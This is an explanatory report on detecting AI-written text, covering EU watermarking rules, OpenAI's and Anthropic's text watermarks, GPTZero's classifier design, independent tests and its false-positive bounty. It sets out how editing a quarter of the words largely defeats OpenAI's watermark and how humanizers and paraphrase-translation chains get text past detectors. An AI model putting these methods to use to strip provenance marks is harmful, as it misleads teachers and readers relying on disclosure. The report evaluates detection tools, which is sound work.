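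Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reported that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and exempts very short texts. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). The duty applies to every provider in the EU, which weakens the worry about rivals there. In August, Anthropic announced a watermark for its chatbot Claude. It uses a version of Google's SynthID system, which Aaronson describes as very similar to his own proposal.

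OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). It said that over the coming weeks it would mark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, for eligible users in the EU. Developers anywhere could turn the watermark on for certain OpenAI models from that day, but OpenAI did not make it a worldwide default.

The basic idea is still Aaronson's, with a restriction on how much the key may influence each choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the steps:

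1. The software uses the key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into groups and give the groups random-looking scores.
2. It shifts the model's choice towards groups with high scores, in such a way that each word keeps its original probability on average.
3. An "entropy budget" caps the shift at a set fraction of the model's uncertainty about the next word.
4. Within the chosen group, the software picks a word using the model's own probabilities.

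Entropy measures that uncertainty. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and a budget of one half would let the key account for half a bit. If one of the two words has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and a watermark can barely influence the choice. Aaronson makes the same point with the example of "2+2=", where the next word is almost certain.

The budget leaves some ordinary randomness in place. In Aaronson's scheme, the key fully determines each choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. But textGrain's design also makes the mark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of n words in which about n^(−p) of the words still carry the mark after editing, while the model's uncertainty per word shrinks like n^(−q). For very long texts, detection is possible with textGrain if p + q is below 1/2, and with Aaronson's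 scheme if 2p + q is below 1. With q = 0.4, for example, p must be below 0.1 for textGrain and below 0.3 for Aaronson's scheme. In a text of 10,000 words, ignoring constant factors, that means about 40% of the words would need to keep textGrain's mark, compared with about 6% for Aaronson's. The two limits are the same when the model has plenty of choice at every word (q = 0).

OpenAI tested the detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of those twice as long. Results for mathematics were "substantially lower", as expected from the entropy budget. If a teacher had 100 essays, 20 of them by AI, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would mean 16 correct flags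 and about one false one. That is far better than the classifier's results, but it assumes that all 20 came unedited from a version of ChatGPT with the watermark switched on.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. In OpenAI's test, the reported detection rate fell from 92% for unedited text to 66% when a tenth of the words were replaced, and to 17% when a quarter were. The drop is steep because a word's score depends on the words before it, so each replacement also spoils the scores of the next few words. If each score depended on the two preceding words, replacing a tenth of the words at random would leave 0.9³, or 73%, of the scores intact, and replacing a quarter would leave 42%.

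It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rollout in the EU. The latest update listed in its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) is the October announcement. According to the same page, OpenAI now marks images and audio with SynthID, and anyone can check them with a public tool. But it limits the text detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. A positive result means that the detector found an OpenAI watermark. It does not identify the user, and Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it does not show how much a person edited the text.

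Anthropic also restricts its detector, although educational organisations are among those that can apply for access, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The EU's grace period ended on 2 December. That day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. When colleagues ask Aaronson how to check their students' work, he mainly sends them to Pangram, which analyses writing style.

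## GPTZero after the withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

Edward Tian was already distancing GPTZero from catching cheats when OpenAI withdrew its classifier on 20 July 2023. About a week earlier, in Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), he said the next version would "not be detecting AI but highlighting what's most human", and added, "We don't want people using our tools to punish students." He thought it made more sense for schools and school boards to measure students' overall AI use and base their policies on it. Ars Technica pointed out that GPTZero's website still advertised the tool as "built for educators" and listed universities that supposedly used it.

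Tian does not seem to have responded publicly to OpenAI's exit. TechHQ's report on the withdrawal quoted him only from the Ars Technica interview. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet argued in *OpenAI Shutting Down Its Detection Tools Means Nearly Nothing* that one bad tool's failure did not reflect on the others, any more than the end of Yugo, a maker of cheap cars, reflected on Mercedes. It now called GPTZero the worst detector available and expected it to disappear too.

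GPTZero continued to sell detection after OpenAI withdrew its classifier. It had raised $3.5 million in May 2023, before the withdrawal, so the loss of a free competitor did not prompt the investment. It had twelve staff by that summer, according to The Daily Princetonian.

### From perplexity to a trained classifier

The first GPTZero applied fixed rules of thumb to a text's perplexity and burstiness. By July 2023 it also had a neural network trained on human and AI writing, and by autumn a trained classifier had replaced the old method. This was the same general approach as OpenAI's classifier, but GPTZero kept retraining its model on newer chatbots and added a third verdict, "mixed", for texts written partly by a person and partly by AI.

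The paper *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the later design. Tian and Alex Cui, the company's co-founder, are both co-authors. The training database holds about 28.5 million documents, including 16 million news articles and 8 million web articles. Only 234,000 are essays, less than 1% of the total, though the company can give a type of text more weight in training.

The examples need cleaning because a classifier will learn any difference between the human and AI texts. In one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals and spacing. A model trained on them could score well from the formatting alone, then mistake a student's neatly typed essay for AI text.

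The classifier gives two kinds of output. For the whole document, it estimates the probabilities of "human", "AI" and "mixed". For each sentence, it estimates the probability that AI wrote it. Training minimises a combined error,

L = L_d + αL_s

where L_d measures the errors on whole documents, L_s measures the errors on sentences, and α sets how much the sentences count.

The third verdict removes an ambiguity. A score of 50% from a detector with only two verdicts could mean high confidence that AI wrote half the text, or uncertainty about who wrote any of it. With three verdicts, the first case might come out as 2% human, 3% AI and 95% mixed, and the second as 50% human, 50% AI and 0% mixed.

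The "AI" verdict also has finer labels for pure AI text, AI text that a tool has paraphrased, and "polished" text, which a human wrote and a language model edited for grammar or clarity. The model thus classifies a student's own essay as AI if a chatbot has edited it in this way. Of 4,631 polished texts in the company's test, it labelled 90% correctly, 247 (5%) as simply AI and 205 (4%) as human. A school that allows grammar help but not ghostwriting would rely on this distinction between polished and other AI text.

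Before showing a result, GPTZero adjusts the probabilities to reduce false positives, which also makes it miss more AI text. The company also trains the detector on disguised AI text. It makes some of this text by having a chatbot paraphrase a text and translate it through up to four languages, and gets some from commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors.

The paper reports tests of GPTZero in five genres, each with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from four recent chatbots. GPTZero caught between 97.4% and 99.7% of the AI texts, with a false positive rate below 1% in every genre. It also caught 93.5% of another 1,000 AI texts that paraphrasing tools and nine humanizers had altered, while its competitor Pangram caught 49.7%. However, GPTZero seems to have been trained on output from the same humanizers, so this test is weak evidence of how it would handle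 text from an unfamiliar one.

The company also chose the test texts and wrote the prompts. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that results on text resembling the training data are "overly optimistic", and that the lack of standard test sets makes cherry-picking easier. They keep the architecture secret, so outsiders can test the detector but cannot rebuild it.

### Writing records and invented citations

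GPTZero also began to offer evidence that did not depend on style. By summer 2023 it had a feature called Origin, which recorded how a writer produced a document in Google Docs. The Daily Princetonian described it as a way for students to prove that they had not used AI. GPTZero advertises a later version, the Writing Report, as a replay of how someone created a text.

Such records are a form of provenance, and they can help accused students defend themselves. Ars Technica retold a USA Today story about a student who had to appear before an honor board because of results from AI detectors. He had panic attacks while preparing his defence. He showed the board his Google Docs history, and the board found no evidence of cheating. The Ars Technica article does not name the detectors.

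A writing record helps only if the student kept one from the start, and a student could still type out a chatbot's answer by hand. The replay might then look suspiciously smooth, but someone would have to judge that. Relying on such records also shifts part of the burden of proof to the student. In the ABA Journal article *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, legal experts worried that schools could discipline students without meaningful evidence, using tools that cannot explain their own decisions.

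GPTZero addresses the second complaint with Deep Scan, a feature that estimates how much each sentence contributes to the verdict. In the company's test on 100 documents, removing the sentences that Deep Scan ranked highest lowered the AI probability. Deep Scan helps a teacher see which sentences led to a high score, but it doesn't rule out that the student wrote them.

Another product, Hallucination Check, looks for invented citations, which language models sometimes produce with plausible titles and authors. In January 2026, GPTZero reported finding such citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*, gives the total as more than 100 invented citations, while GPTZero now refers to more than 100 papers. These totals are not equivalent, since one paper can contain several invented citations.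 GPTZero also lists examples from government reports and from research by the consulting firms Deloitte, Ernst & Young and KPMG.

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so an invented citation is much better evidence than a style score. But this check only catches people who did not verify their references, and an invented citation does not prove that AI wrote the text around it.

### The sale to Superhuman

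GPTZero partnered with the American Federation of Teachers, a US teachers' union, and raised another $10 million in 2024. But the University of Toronto discourages the use of all AI detectors, according to *Finding ChatGPT*, the university's admiring profile of Cui, who studied there.

In June 2026, Superhuman, which sells AI writing help and was formerly called Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero. Lichtenberg reported in October that GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue. The companies did not disclose the price, but a person familiar with the deal said it was at least a tenfold return on the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised. Tian and Cui now run a combined "authenticity" team at Superhuman.

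The sale fits what Tian told The Daily Princetonian in 2023, that he wanted to build "the writing platform of the future" as well as a detector. It also creates a conflict of interest. Superhuman earns money when people use AI to improve their writing, and GPTZero has to decide how much improvement makes a text "polished" and whether to classify it as AI. A more lenient label would suit Superhuman's customers, while a teacher might want a stricter one. There is no sign so far that the sale has changed the labels.

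### An outside test and GPTZero's reply

Two economists at the University of Chicago ran the most detailed independent test of GPTZero after 2023. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They had four language models write a matching passage for each. They then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Pangram, and Originality) and OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2.

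At a threshold of 0.5, the old detector flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written. The commercial tools did far better. The table compares GPTZero with Pangram at different text lengths, and its ranges cover the genres and, for missed texts, the four language models.

| Typical length | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed |
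|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790 to 970 words | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 to 460 words | 0.5–1% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.1% | 0–1% |
| 80 to 130 words | 1–2.4% | 0.5–7% | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2% |
| under 50 words | 0–3.3% | 0–44% | 0–2.5% | 0–22% |

The highest miss rates in the bottom row seem to come from groups of only nine news texts. All the figures are somewhat too favorable, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then scored. Even so, GPTZero flagged far fewer human texts than in most of the university tests of early 2023.

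They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. In GPTZero's own paper, which used newer versions and different humanizers, GPTZero did better than Pangram. A detector's performance on humanized text evidently depends heavily on which humanizing methods its developers have studied.

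For schools, the most important part of the study is its test of "policy caps". A school chooses the highest false positive rate it will accept, sets the detector's threshold to stay under that cap, and sees how much AI text the detector still catches. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI passages, but with a cap of 0.5%, it missed all of them. Pangram missed less than 0.4% at the 0.5% cap, and Jabarian and Imas concluded that only Pangram could meet that cap and still detect AI text reliably.

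This collapse happened because nearly all of GPTZero's scores were close to 0 or 1. Its false positive rate was 0.71%, or about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Raising the threshold could not separate these passages from the AI texts because they had the same top scores. The false positive rate fell below 0.5% only when the threshold was so high that GPTZero flagged nothing.

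GPTZero replied that the researchers should have used its software's verdict on the whole document instead of the average of the sentence probabilities. The company repeated the test with the document verdict and a model from December 2025. It reported one false positive among the 1,992 human passages (0.05%) and 52 misses among the 7,968 AI passages (0.7%). On those figures, GPTZero would easily meet the 0.5% cap.

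The objection is reasonable, but the company changed both the model and the output it read, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from correcting the researchers' mistake. GPTZero also claimed a narrow win over Pangram, which had one false positive and 85 misses. For that comparison, GPTZero seems to have used its own December model and Pangram results collected for the original study. In another post, GPTZero says that comparisons that ignore model versions are often "meaningless".

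### GPTZero 5.0 and its bounty

GPTZero's advertised false positive rate has fallen quickly. The company once promised a rate under 1%, and later reported 0.24% in its own comparison covering 3,000 human and AI texts. It claims that version 5.0 has a rate below 0.002% (1 in 50,000) for essay-length texts.

The announcement is undated, but the release probably came in November 2026. MPGone, a marketing blog, was still using model 4.1o when it tested GPTZero on 22 October.

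On another page, GPTZero puts the false positive rate of version 5.0 below 0.03%, or "about 1 in 4,000 human texts". This may be compatible with the first claim, since short texts are harder to classify and the second figure may include them. A university that checked 50,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag at most one at the first rate and about 12 at the second. At the 0.71% that Jabarian and Imas measured in 2025, it would wrongly flag about 355.

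Establishing a very low false positive rate takes a large test. If a detector flags none of n human texts as AI-written, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a rate of 1 in 50,000, GPTZero would have to test about 150,000 human texts without flagging any. It has millions of human documents and may have run such a test, but neither page describes one.

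The largest test the company describes used 10,402 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 research collection. GPTZero reports no false positives, which is impressive but only rules out false positive rates above about 1 in 3,500. For the 914 essays by English language learners, the group detectors most often wrongly flagged in 2023, the result only rules out rates above about 1 in 300.

The company is also offering money for mistakes. GPTZero will pay $1,000 to the first person who finds a human text that meets all of these conditions:

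- It has at least 750 consecutive words.
- Someone wrote it in 2020 or earlier, and there is proof that it existed then and has not changed since.
- GPTZero 5.0 rates it as at least 75% AI. A "mixed" verdict does not count.
- It is ordinary writing meant for people to read. Machine translations, repeated phrases and "trick passages" do not count.

A second prize pays $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 words. The text must be published but has no stated date limit.

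Paying for counterexamples is more than most companies do, and the date limit in the first challenge is sensible because nobody could have used ChatGPT in 2020. But the rules exclude many of the cases that matter in schools. An essay that a student wrote this year cannot win either prize unless someone publishes it, even if the student has a complete record of writing it. Short answers and wrong "mixed" verdicts do not qualify either, though a teacher could well accuse a student because of a "mixed" verdict. Most of GPTZero's false accusations in the 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues were weaker verdicts on machine-translated texts, and similar mistakes today would probably not win a prize.

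The prizes are also small compared with the cost of searching. At the 2025 prices that Jabarian and Imas recorded, GPTZero charged about 10 cents to check 750 words. If it really flags one such text in 50,000, finding one would cost about $5,000 on average, five times the prize. For the $100 prize, the search would cover its cost only if the false positive rate were above about 1 in 2,500. GPTZero offers free credits to researchers, which lowers the cost. Still, an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence for the advertised rate, especially since nobody would know how many texts people had tried.

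### Independent tests in 2026

The announcement also cites outside studies, which GPTZero selected and summarised. In one, a researcher named Chakrabarty ran 187 books by African and diaspora authors through detectors to look for bias, and GPTZero scored every book as 0.0% AI. MPGone's October test covered 28 texts of roughly 280 to 390 words, and GPTZero correctly classified all 16 AI texts and all 12 human ones.

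The last column of the next table gives the highest false positive rate compatible with each result at the 95% confidence level. The tests used different versions of GPTZero, and only the PERSUADE result is clearly for version 5.0.

| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPGone | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Chakrabarty's books | 187 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 14 | 1.1% |
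| GPTZero's repeat of their test | 1,992 | 1 | 0.24% |
| GPTZero on PERSUADE essays | 10,402 | 0 | 0.03% |

These results are all consistent with a very good detector, but none comes close to confirming 0.002%. The two lowest limits also come from the company's own tests. Published books and public essay collections may differ from the work that detectors now judge, which people often write with some help from AI.

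Complaints about detectors have spread beyond schools. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on editors who use detectors to screen submissions and on writers who say detectors wrongly flagged their work as AI-written. GPTZero says that no detector is 100% accurate and recommends using its result as "a conversation starter, and not as the final verdict".

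Individual mistakes matter much less when a detector is used to measure AI use across a large group, as Tian had proposed in July 2023. Researchers at the University of Washington compared four commercial detectors on control articles and chose GPTZero because it did best. They used it to estimate that 25.7% of the ophthalmology research articles they sampled from 2025 contained likely AI text, none of it disclosed, according to GPTZero's summary. A false positive rate of 1% would change that estimate by less than one percentage point. But a university that checked 50,000 honest essays with the same false positive rate would wrongly flag the work of 500 students.
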